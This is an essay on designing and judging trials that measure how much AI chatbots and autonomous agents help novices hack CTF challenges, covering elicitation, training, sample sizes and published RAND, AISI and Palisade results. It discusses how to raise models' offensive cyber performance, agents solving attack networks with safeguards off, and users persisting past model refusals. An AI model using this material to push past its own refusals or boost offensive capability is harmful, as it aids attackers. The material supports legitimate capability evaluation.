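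Nobody can observe the attainable rates directly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal, since a new prompt or scaffold might succeed where earlier ones failed. Researchers can still put plausible limits on the gaps between attainable and measured rates. Suppose they measure a 28-point advantage for the agent and believe the chat gap is between 5 and 25 points and the agent gap between 0 and 5. The attainable advantage is then between 28 − 25 + 0 = 3 points and 28 − 5 + 5 = 28 points. This range is uncomfortably wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 28 points alone.

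### Novices who scored below the model itself

The best evidence on the size of the chat gap comes from biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology tasks with or without access to several AI models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each.

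Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

The researchers also gave the written questions to the models alone, with a plain prompt and no worked examples. These are some of the average scores, in percent:

| Question set | Novices with AI | Model alone | Experts without AI |
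|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3 | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2 | 60.5 | no figure |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 41.1 | 31.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 21.1 | no figure |

On molecular biology, the novices scored 24 points lower than a model working alone, and on LAB-Bench they scored 18 points lower. They would have done better by copying the model's answers. Better prompts might have raised the model's score, so the gap could be even larger.

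Part of the shortfall may have come from participants choosing the wrong model. The model-alone score is an average over models for the pathogen test, but it is the best model's score for Humanity's Last Exam and apparently for the top two rows. Participants had to guess which model was best, whereas the researchers could pick the top score afterwards. This part of the gap would disappear in a trial with only one model.

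Humanity's Last Exam looks like a case where people added something to the AI, but the set had only 18 questions. A score of 27.8% is five right answers, and the best model's 21.1% is about four. A few participants also recognised questions from this set and LAB-Bench that someone had posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early.

People did worse than the AI they were using. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that some novices relied on the models too little, which would include overruling correct answers. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers.

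In a CTF, more of the chat gap probably comes from what people ask and which output they paste. Participants in the university competition described earlier rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggestions. A person can also run a suggested command to see whether it works, which is harder to do with an answer about virology. The 24-point figure therefore shows that a chat gap can be large, but it doesn't estimate the gap in hacking.

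Hacking researchers also can't copy the model-alone test directly, because a model in a chat window without tools can't run anything. The nearest equivalent is to have a practised person use the same window, carry out the model's commands faithfully and send it the complete output. Comparing a few such people with the ordinary chat arm would give a rough estimate of the gap.

### What outside teams got from agents

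Early tests can also greatly understate what agents can do. Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities that first reported a 5% success rate on one type of memory bug. Google's Project Zero raised the rate to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On the InterCode hacking tasks, Palisade's researchers reached 92% after five weeks of work, compared with a reported 40% in earlier tests. Petrov and Volkov attribute both InterCode figures to GPT-4o, but the 40% comes from a 2023 paper and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so a newer model may account for some of the improvement.

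Palisade tested whether outside teams could get better performance from AI agents than it could. In March 2025 it invited AI teams to compete alongside people in two online CTFs. The first had 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven competing agents solved 19.

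One of those four took about 500 hours to develop, and another was the agent that took 17, so hours of work were a poor guide to the score. However, the challenges were too easy to show how much the other 483 hours had improved the agent. The 17-hour agent didn't enter the second, harder competition, where the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 challenges.

Palisade also entered Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt for CTFs. It was one of the four that solved 19 of 20 challenges, but in the second competition it solved only 5 of 62. About two-thirds of those 62 required interacting with an external machine, which Palisade hadn't designed its scaffold to do. This is the poor-scaffold case from the table. A chat participant with a laptop could have connected to the same machines by hand, so a trial using this agent could have made agents look worse than chatbots.

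Even an open competition doesn't show the most that agents can do. Palisade invited nine companies that build offensive AI and none accepted, although one other company joined without an invitation. Teams also chose their own models, so the rankings don't separate a team's skill at elicitation from its choice of model.

Prize competitions have another drawback for a trial comparing chat with agents, because they reduce only the agent gap. Researchers who adopt a winning agent but recruit untrained people for the chat arm increase the bias in the agent's favour. They could hold a similar competition for chat users, or at least ask skilled ones to write the chat arm's instructions.

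### Equal effort, best effort or the attacker's effort

Researchers can spend equal effort on both arms, make the best effort they can on both, or match the effort that the attackers they are worried about would make.

Equal effort is hard to define. Suppose 40 chat participants each receive four hours of training. Matching the total would give the agent's engineers 160 hours, while matching the preparation behind each participant's session would give them four. The two counts differ because the engineers' work benefits everyone in the agent arm, while an hour of training helps only the person who attends. Neither count produces equal gaps, and the gaps cancel out only if they are equal. If the agent starts with good prompts and the participants have never used AI, the same amount of work will probably improve the chat arm much more.

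Making the best effort in both arms is meant to bring both gaps close to zero. This is the natural choice for estimating the effect of the interface, or what attackers might eventually achieve. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, observes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough. The paper leaves the right amount as an open question.

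In the chat arm, a best effort to get good performance can also change the participants' own hacking skill. Someone who has practised CTFs with a chatbot for three months has probably learned some hacking and is no longer the novice the study set out to test. Researchers can limit this by teaching participants to use AI without teaching them to hack, but the two are hard to separate when participants practise on realistic challenges.

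Evaluators can match their effort to that of whoever might misuse the model. Shah and colleagues define sufficient elicitation as the amount that a motivated bad actor would carry out. They consider exceeding the attacker's effort, adjusted for quality, but think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of time. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical ability, computing resources, and the subject knowledge needed to write prompts and judge answers.

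Under this approach, unequal effort may be part of what the study should measure. If today's novices use chatbots badly but can download an agent that experts have already tuned, then 40% and 68% are the right rates for them, and the difference is 28 points. Much of the agent's benefit to them comes from the experts' skill at elicitation. The 28 points would therefore be a misleading estimate of the benefit of running commands automatically, because good instructions might give chat users much of that skill.

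The main weakness is that researchers have to guess what attackers will do, and the guess goes out of date as people learn. The European code of practice also sets two requirements that can conflict. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must be at least state of the art and must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use. One setup could satisfy both requirements for an agent that anyone can download, but not for a novice with a chatbot, because novices don't prompt at a state-of-the-art level.

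The attacker-matched approach seems best for decisions about a particular group of attackers, while the best-effort approach seems best for isolating the effect of the interface. Equal effort is hard to justify for either purpose, although publishing the hours spent on each arm helps readers judge the gaps between arms. A team that needs both answers could match the main trial to the attacker and add a small group of practised AI users in the chat arm.

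### Tuning challenges and stopping rules

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist that AISI introduced to make its teams' results easier to reproduce and compare. Researchers following it establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot before an experiment. They keep test material out of the tuning and report changes that failed as well as those that worked. The checklist also covers the craft of elicitation, which includes fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will keep evolving.

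AISI wrote the protocol for experiments on models, but most of it also applies to chat users. A pilot might show, for example, that half the participants never attach the challenge files. Researchers could fix this egregious failure with one line in the instructions.

Tuning an agent, like choosing a scaffold, needs its own set of challenges, because tuning on the trial's challenges may fit the agent to them specifically. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets, and refers readers to AISI's protocol for more detail. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune on roughly 70–80% and keep 20–30% for the final measurement.

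In a human trial with 40 challenges, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the participants. The Network offers the percentages as a rule of thumb for automated tests, and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Researchers running a human trial can tune the agent on older public challenges and save all the new ones for participants. Participants in both arms can also practise on the old challenges. Whoever designs the training shouldn't see the trial challenges, or the lessons may become tailored to them.

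A stopping rule prevents researchers from tuning an agent until it produces the result they expected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed one in early guidelines (2024). Engineers fix every "spurious" failure, one that has little to do with the model's ability, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions. They also work on the more serious causes of failure until they have addressed all the major types, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. After the final test, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't yet run a full evaluation with them.

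METR also allows evaluators to repair spurious failures during the final test and run the task again. This would be unfair in a chat-against-agent trial, since engineers can patch an agent overnight but can't undo a chat participant's misunderstanding. Staff should make repairs during the pilot and, once the trial starts, fix only technical faults, such as a crashed laptop or an expired login, in both arms.

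Another option is to stop tuning when the score levels off, but a plateau is hard to detect with a small tuning set. With 20 challenges, one lucky solve raises the score by 5 percentage points, so engineers need repeated runs to tell whether a new prompt helped. If the agent does much worse on fresh challenges than on the tuning set, the engineers may have fitted it too closely to the tuning challenges. The same gap can appear when the tuning challenges are public and their solutions were in the model's training data.

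Researchers should record each change, the reason for it and its effect, and the hours spent on each arm. Such records are rarely public. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) examined three developers' reports from spring 2025, and none gave full details of its elicitation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends sending the record and the transcripts of individual runs to independent reviewers. For the chat arm, reviewers would receive the training materials and the participants' conversations.

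### Training participants to use the AI

Training participants is the most direct way to reduce the chat gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, draws on interviews about human uplift studies. Most interviewees thought that participants in tests of maximum capability should be trained to use AI or already know the tools. The standard warns that training can be a confounder and suggests also giving it to the control group. For instance, if only the AI group received training and it included hacking examples, some of the group's uplift could come from those examples.

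*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* handled this by giving every participant four hours of AI training before assigning them to arms. Those who received AI still struggled to get accurate answers for their tasks. In the cloning task, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences. Some of this difficulty presumably came from limits of the models that training participants could not have overcome. Because everyone received the training, the trial can't show how much it helped.

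Heavier AI use didn't clearly help either. In the cell culture task, the odds of success were 1.39 times as high with more intensive use, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have hurt, made no difference or helped a lot.

Researchers comparing chat with agents also have to teach two different skills. Chat users need to learn to send complete error messages and to start a new conversation with a good summary, while agent users need to learn to state the goal, read the log and interrupt a loop. Researchers could teach everyone the basics before random assignment, then hold separate sessions of equal length using the same practice challenges. Training everyone to a fixed standard, such as completing two practice challenges without help, would even out skill better than a fixed number of hours. This training needs a time limit, and researchers should keep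 people who don't meet the standard in the trial, because dropping them would undo the random assignment if more people failed in one arm.

A few hours can't replace long experience. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use generative AI. Other remedies from their interviews include screening recruits for AI skill, adjusting for it in the analysis, and randomising experienced and inexperienced users separately so that each arm gets the same mix (stratified randomisation).

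The same mix in each arm makes the groups comparable but doesn't make the gaps equal, because skill may matter more in chat. Suppose that half the participants in the invented example are experienced with AI:

| | Chat | Agent | Agent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 25% | 65% | 40 points |
| Experienced | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Average | 40% | 68% | 28 points |

If 80% of future attackers were experienced, the average advantage would fall to about 21 points, even if neither product changed. Reporting the two groups separately lets readers make this adjustment. The result is approximate, because people who have used AI a lot often know more about computers too, and training a novice to prompt well wouldn't supply that knowledge.

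## Designing a trial that holds the model fixed

To isolate the effect of the interface, researchers need the same model in both arms throughout the trial. The cheapest order of work is to freeze the model, connect both arms to it, test the other features with agents working alone, choose the challenges, and only then settle on a design and recruit people.

### Freezing one snapshot

A snapshot is a saved version of a model that its provider no longer changes. Researchers can lose access to a snapshot before a study begins, as happened to the team mentioned earlier whose model began refusing more requests. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while planning its cybersecurity experiment, the team had also noticed that publicly available models could run code in their own environments and install Python tools. Code execution matters as much as refusals do, because a chatbot that runs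 code by itself is already partway to being an agent.

The remedies proposed in the interviews depend on the provider, which could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label both the model and its configuration, and offer older snapshots through secure research access. A team without such an arrangement can at least request a dated version through the API and ask how long it will stay available. It could also use a model with downloadable weights, which no provider can update remotely, although the best closed models may be more capable.

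Both arms should reach the model through one server that the researchers control. The server specifies the same model version and settings for every request, including how long the model may reason before it answers, and keeps a log. It also makes it easier to apply the same safeguards to both arms. The researchers need to switch off any code execution that the provider includes in chat by default.

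Running both arms at the same time, with half of each day's participants in each, also helps because an unnoticed model update then affects both. If the chat sessions ran in September and the agent sessions in November, an update between them would leave the arms using different versions of the model. If the daily test requests described earlier reveal a change, the team can pause the trial and analyse the sessions before and after the change as separate blocks.

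### Testing features with agents alone

Suppose a team hasn't decided which of two scaffolds its agent should use, or whether to allow network access, add interactive tools or raise the token limit. These four choices give 16 combinations. Running each combination five times on 20 practice challenges takes 1,600 runs, which would cost about $16,000 at the $10 average that AISI reported for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. Paying 222 people $30 an hour for an eight-hour day costs about $53,000 and, as the calculation below shows, provides enough participants for only one comparison.

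The team can halve the number of combinations it tests with a fractional design, which uses 8 of the 16, chosen so that each feature is on in four and off in the other four. With this design, however, the team cannot tell some interactions apart. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, both the full and fractional designs are factorial protocols, as opposed to locking a single scaffold.

Agents can also find faults in the challenges. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested using agents as extra participants in pilot studies, where they might expose brittle tasks and unintended shortcuts at low cost.

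The human trial should vary a feature only if it clearly changed the agents' scores and somebody could act on the result, for example by restricting network access. The team can fix the other features at sensible settings and report them. A small human pilot is still necessary because screening with agents will miss anything that matters only when a person is present, such as whether the log is readable or how easily someone can interrupt the agent. Screening can also flag problems that a person would solve in seconds.

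### Challenges that are neither too hard nor too easy

A trial will find no difference between its arms if the challenges are so hard that almost nobody in either arm solves them (a floor effect) or so easy that almost everyone does (a ceiling effect). Either effect can make a useful agent look useless, and a set of challenges can quickly go from one extreme to the other.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step company network from AISI's token-budget tests. It did so in 3 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The hardest of the networks AISI built later, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run,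 without human help and with safeguards off. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the two newer models solved it the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. A score that counted only successes would therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol at the floor and both newer models at the ceiling.

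Other measures still separate the two successful models. The median solve took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A trial should therefore record time and cost. At these speeds, a network like Zero Energy wouldn't suit an eight-hour session. Most runs would be unfinished when the session ended, so success rates that are near the maximum when agents have unlimited time could be near zero in the trial.

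RAND's challenges also became easier. Sperisen and colleagues report that novices using chatbots from August 2025 found them hard even with eight hours to work, but that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. Challenges from last year are therefore a poor default for a new trial.

Researchers need to test challenges on the exact model snapshot that participants will use. A reasonable target might be a set that pilot participants solve 20–40% of the time in chat and a lone agent solves at most about 80% of the time. The set should cover a range of difficulty, in case the pilot results are misleading. Choosing challenges by the agent's results alone can bias the trial, because a set of challenges the agent has already solved favours the agent arm. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges hard for people were easy for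 agents, and vice versa.

Partial credit reduces floor effects. AISI reports that the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. No model had yet finished the attack, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given both models zero.

The steps vary in difficulty, however. The best run in those tests completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but AISI equates that to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need (43%). The significance of a three-step difference therefore depends on which steps they are.

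Partial credit can also penalise participants who take an unexpected route. If the designers expected participants to get administrator access with a stolen password, a checklist of the intended steps will undercount the progress of someone who gets it another way. Researchers can reduce this risk by using broad milestones that almost any successful attack has to pass, such as getting a first foothold, gaining higher privileges and reaching the target. Anyone who judges whether a participant reached a milestone shouldn't know which arm the participant was in. Researchers should also decide before the trial whether the main result is flags or milestones, so that they can't pick whichever looks better.

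### Four designs

| Design | What it estimates | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, one model | Effect of the agent against chat for that model | Doesn't show which part of the agent helps, or whether the result holds for another model |
| Ladder of arms, adding one feature at a time | Gain from each feature, given the ones already added | Each gain may be too small to detect, and depends on the order |
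| 2 by 2 of model and interface | Agent's effect on each model, and the interaction | Needs a very large sample |
| Crossover, in which each person uses both interfaces | Effect of the agent against chat, within the same people | Learning carries over from one period to the next |

The two-arm trial is the easiest to run and interpret. If both arms have the same model snapshot, safeguards, session length and token cap, random assignment lets researchers estimate how many points the agent added to scores with this model, for these people and challenges. The result doesn't show whether shell access, automatic retries or the scaffold's instructions caused the gain, which is why the screening with agents alone comes first.

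A ladder design, in which each arm adds a feature to the one before, separates the causes further. One version has five arms: no AI, chat, chat with code execution, an agent with a shell, and an agent with a shell and network access. In the third arm, the model can test a script in a sealed environment, but only the participant can interact with the target. The difference in results between neighbouring arms is the gain from the added feature.

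That reading is valid only if neighbouring arms differ in one thing. Moving from chat with code execution to an agent with a shell can change the scaffold as well as the permissions, because the agent runs in a loop that continues after each result. Using the same scaffold in the last three arms and varying only the permissions avoids this problem. The gains also depend on the order of the steps. Network access may add a lot to an agent with a shell and little to a chatbot, and a single ladder measures only one of these gains. With four neighbouring comparisons, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can approach one in five.

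The 2 by 2 design tests an old and a new model in both interfaces, then finds the interaction using the subtraction set out earlier. This could be worth the trouble because a scaffold's effect may depend on the model. Tang and colleagues' four scaffolds got very different results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all performed about equally badly with weaker models. A team that tested only a weak model might conclude that the software around a model hardly matters. The design requires two frozen snapshots, and a provider may be about to retire the older one.

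### Learning between periods of a crossover

In a crossover trial, each participant's results with chat are compared with their own results with the agent, so differences in hacking skill largely cancel out. Half the participants use chat first and half use the agent first, with different challenges in each period.

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared a coding assistant with an agent in this way. Twenty students each spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which offers chat and code completion, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that can run commands and edit files. The researchers randomised the order and gave each student the same type of task in both periods. Students completed 25% of tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands, a statistically significant difference.

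The trial didn't hold the model fixed. OpenHands always ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the students could choose any model that Copilot offered, including Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Chen and colleagues considered these models similarly proficient, and letting students choose reflects how people use Copilot. But some of the 35-point gap could come from students picking a weaker model. The trial also put the agent at a disadvantage, because all the students used Copilot at least weekly, none had used a coding agent before, and the researchers had picked tasks that existing agents failed to solve alone.

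Random order removes the effect of practice only if people learn equally from both interfaces. In an invented example, chat users solve 30% of challenges in the first period and agent users solve 48%, so the agent's true advantage is 18 points. Chat users type every command themselves and learn enough to add 12 points to their second-period score. Agent users mostly watch and gain only 2 points.

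| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, then agent | 30% | 60% |
| Agent, then chat | 48% | 32% |

The agent averages 54% and chat averages 31%, so the crossover estimates the agent's advantage at 23 points. If both groups had gained 7 points from practice, the averages would have been 51.5% and 33.5%, and the crossover would have given the correct estimate of 18 points.

Unequal learning is a realistic worry in hacking studies. Tang and colleagues observed that some participants with little or no knowledge of CTFs used the AI to learn missing concepts quickly, and then solved challenges they couldn't otherwise have approached. Medical researchers can wait for a drug to leave the body between periods, but participants in a hacking study would still remember what they learned after a week's break.

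Comparing the two orders can reveal unequal learning, but a small crossover will often miss it because the comparison is between different people. The fallback is to analyse only the first period as an ordinary two-arm trial, but a crossover usually has too few people for that.

Testing the conditions in a fixed order makes the model's effect harder to isolate. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a study in which 62 Meta employees attempted hacking challenges for an hour with a search engine, then different challenges for an hour with a search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. An improvement in the second hour could come from the model, practice or easier challenges, and a decline could come from fatigue.

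*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing vulnerable code, has a better template. Participants completed two training scenarios, then had 30 minutes for each of four more, two by hand and two with an AI assistant. Some participants did each scenario by hand and others did it with the assistant, so an easy scenario couldn't favour one condition. Web access was the same in both conditions. Researchers could copy this layout for a crossover trial comparing chat with an agent, adding practice in both interfaces at the start and randomising the order. The extra practice should leave participants less to learn between periods.

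### Keeping human supervision constant

Participants tend to change how closely they supervise the AI unless the rules specify it. Many participants in Tang and colleagues' competition intended to work cooperatively with the assistant but began handing it whole tasks under time pressure. In a trial, such a change would mean that the first and last hours tested different ways of working.

The rules should state whether participants may suggest an approach, type commands themselves and run several agents at once. The software can enforce some of this, for instance by pausing the agent after every 20 commands until the participant chooses to continue, redirect it or stop. In a ladder, every agent arm should have the same pause. Otherwise participants may watch less closely as the agent gains permissions, and the measured effect of network access would then include the effect of reduced attention.

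Supervision can't be identical in the chat and agent arms, because a chat user has to handle every command. Making agent users approve each command would bring the arms closer, but it would remove much of what distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. For most purposes, it seems better to fix one realistic level of supervision for the agent arm and treat the remaining difference as part of the interface.

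Counting interventions helps check whether participants followed the rules, but adjusting scores for that count can mislead. People step in when an agent is stuck, so runs with many interventions will often have low scores even if every intervention helped.

### How many people

Suppose each participant attempts one challenge, 30% succeed with chat and 48% with the agent. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a real gap of this size would produce a statistically significant result four times out of five. With the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each arm is

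n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 0.18² ≈ 111.

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power, the second measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and 0.18 is the gap. The total is about 222 people. Paskov and colleagues' median study had 110 participants. Split evenly, that is enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 26 points or more from the same 30% starting point. Aguirre and colleagues' RAND trial had 157 participants, enough in a two-arm design to detect a gap of about 21 points.

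Estimating an interaction takes a much larger sample than estimating a main effect. In a 2 by 2 trial, the average effect of the agent compares one half of the participants with the other half. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, each measured in only half of the participants. This doubles the standard error, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains, so matching the precision of the main effect takes four times as many participants. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the sample has to grow by another factor of four, to 16 times the original size.

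| What the trial has to detect | People in total |
|---|---|
| Average agent effect of 18 points | about 222 |
| Interaction of 18 points | about 890 |
| Interaction of 9 points | about 3,560 |

Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. A team looking for the 9-point interaction with 222 people would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a significant result. A significant result would also be misleading, because the estimate would have to be at least 25 points, nearly three times the true value.

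Some interactions are larger than the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the size to expect depends on the interaction's shape. If an agent adds 36 points to the new model and nothing to the old one, its average effect is 18 points and the interaction is 36, so about 222 people would be enough to detect either. The required sample grows steeply as the interaction shrinks. For a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists a total of 664 people for an interaction of 0.6, 2,656 for one of 0.3 and 10,624 for one of 0.15. A team that expects a large interaction can therefore plan a 2 by 2 trial, but one that only wants to check for a small interaction probably can't run a large enough trial.

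Ladders need many participants because they split one gain into several smaller ones, which are harder to detect. If three features each contribute 6 of the 18 points, detecting the step from 30% to 36% takes about 960 people per arm, or 4,800 in five arms. With a few hundred participants, it makes more sense to keep two or three arms that are far apart on the ladder.

A crossover trial needs about a quarter as many people as a two-arm trial, or 56 instead of 222, if the correlation between a person's scores in the two periods is 0.5. Each person does twice the work, and the saving depends on people learning equally from the first period whichever condition they start with.

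Giving everyone more challenges helps too, but with diminishing returns, because one person's results resemble one another. With m challenges each and a correlation of r between any two of a person's results, the sample shrinks to

n × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

At r = 0.3, five challenges reduce the 111 people per arm to 49, and 20 challenges reduce them to 37.

### The number of tasks and the script-kiddie trial

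Adding participants can't make up for having too few tasks. An agent may help a great deal with one challenge and not at all with another. If its effect varies between challenges with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over eight challenges has a standard error of at least 20/√8, or 7.1 points, even with unlimited participants. But detecting an 18-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of 6.4 points or less. This limit doesn't apply if the researchers care only about those eight challenges, but they usually want to draw conclusions about hacking more widely.

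*Script Kiddie Uplift* shows how this can affect a real result. In its human experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack scenarios. Experts had checked that the steps in each scenario were feasible, and the score was the number of steps completed. People with AI-written code had a 0.88-step advantage over people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight scenarios.

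A second analysis estimated the effect separately for each scenario and then combined the eight results. It gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform one without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result wasn't statistically significant. The study attributes this to the small number of tasks, which is plausible because both analyses point in the same direction. There is good evidence that the code helped these novices on these scenarios, but weaker evidence that it would help on others.

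The study also found that weaker participants benefited more. Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be regression to the mean. If participants were ranked by their scores without AI, the lower group would include people who had a bad day, and they would tend to improve on the next attempt with or without help.

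The trial compared code written by AI with internet access alone. The abstract calls the participants "code-assisted", which leaves open whether they got the code by talking to a model or received it ready-made. If it was ready-made, the trial measured how well novices can use finished code, not how well they can prompt. In a chat arm, participants would also have to ask for the code, and in an agent arm, the agent would do much of the work of running it. The 0.88 steps are therefore not an estimate for either interface and can't show how the two compare.

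In a chat-against-agent trial, researchers should rotate challenges so that each appears equally often in both arms, and report results for each challenge. The statistical model should account for differences between challenges as well as between participants. When money is short, adding challenges may improve the result more than adding participants.

### Analysing people in the arm they joined

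Some people in the agent arm will use the agent as a chatbot, asking it questions and copying the answers into their own terminal without ever letting it run a command. Dropping these people from the analysis or moving them to the chat arm would undo the random assignment.

Suppose the chat arm solves 30% of the challenges and the agent arm solves 48%. A quarter of the people in the agent arm only chat. They are less confident with computers and solve 15%, while the rest of the arm solves 59%. Comparing 59% with 30% gives an advantage of 29 points, which is too high because the comparison excludes less confident people from the agent arm but not from the chat arm.

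The main analysis should compare everyone as assigned, which gives 18 points. This is the effect of offering people the agent, including the fact that some won't use it. Researchers who want the effect on people who do use it can divide by the share who did:

18 / 0.75 = 24 points.

In the example, this is correct. If a quarter of the people in the chat arm also solve 15%, the others there must solve 35%, and 59 − 35 = 24. The division assumes that people in the agent arm who only chat would have done equally well in the chat arm, and that nobody in the chat arm had access to an agent. The first assumption is more plausible if the agent's message box looks and works like the chat window. Researchers should also define "use" before the trial, for instance as letting the agent run at least one command.

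The second assumption may fail if chat participants can install an agent of their own. Paskov and colleagues collected remedies for forbidden AI use, including locked-down laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. Some interviewees would then exclude the rule-breakers, but this can bias the result if rule-breakers differ from other participants, so it is better as a secondary check. If everyone is kept in and 5% of the chat arm uses an agent, the calculation becomes 18 / (0.75 − 0.05), or about 26 points.

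People who leave early create the same difficulty. For the Meta study, 141 people volunteered, 97 were eligible, 85 had a scheduled session and 62 completed both stages. Assigning people only after they arrive and finish the shared training keeps most of these losses out of the comparison. Some will still leave once they know which arm they are in, perhaps because copying commands back and forth is tedious. If 10 of 111 chat participants leave, their missing results could move that arm's score by up to 9 points, half the gap the trial is designed to detect.

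## Judging published comparisons of chatbot users and agents

In May and June 2026, RAND published two reports that used the same set of hacking challenges. People with chatbots mostly failed the challenges, and then an agent solved all of them. The model, the operator and several other things changed along with the interface, so the reports are not the controlled test of chatbots against agents that they resemble.

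### RAND's trial with chatbots

Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a complete hacking operation broken into questions.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The effect of AI on completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at any skill level. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

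The chatbots may have had an effect on the easiest chain even though the result was not significant. The full sample could reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more, and novices were just part of it. If half of the participants were novices, and 30% of novices succeeded without AI, the 95% interval around the 18-point estimate would run from roughly −3 to 39. The 13-point difference between novices and technical participants would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The evidence on the harder chains is much firmer, because if almost nobody with a chatbot succeeded, uplift there can't have been large.

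Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't significant either. AI may also have changed who finished. If some slow novices finished only because they had AI, their times would count only in the AI group, and the speed-up for the other novices would be larger than 2.2 times.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than a boost on every task. This pattern could mean that chat users were stuck on execution, which is the part an agent automates, or that the 2025 models gave poor advice on the later steps, in which case a better chatbot would help too.

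Refusals also hindered people. Half of the roughly 78 people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-ups.

### The re-test with Claude Code

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the model fees for the whole set were under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person intervened only to get around hung processes.

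| | Trial, 2025–26 | Re-test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot | Claude Code |
| Who used the shell | Participant | AI |
| Operator | Novices and technical participants | RAND's researchers |
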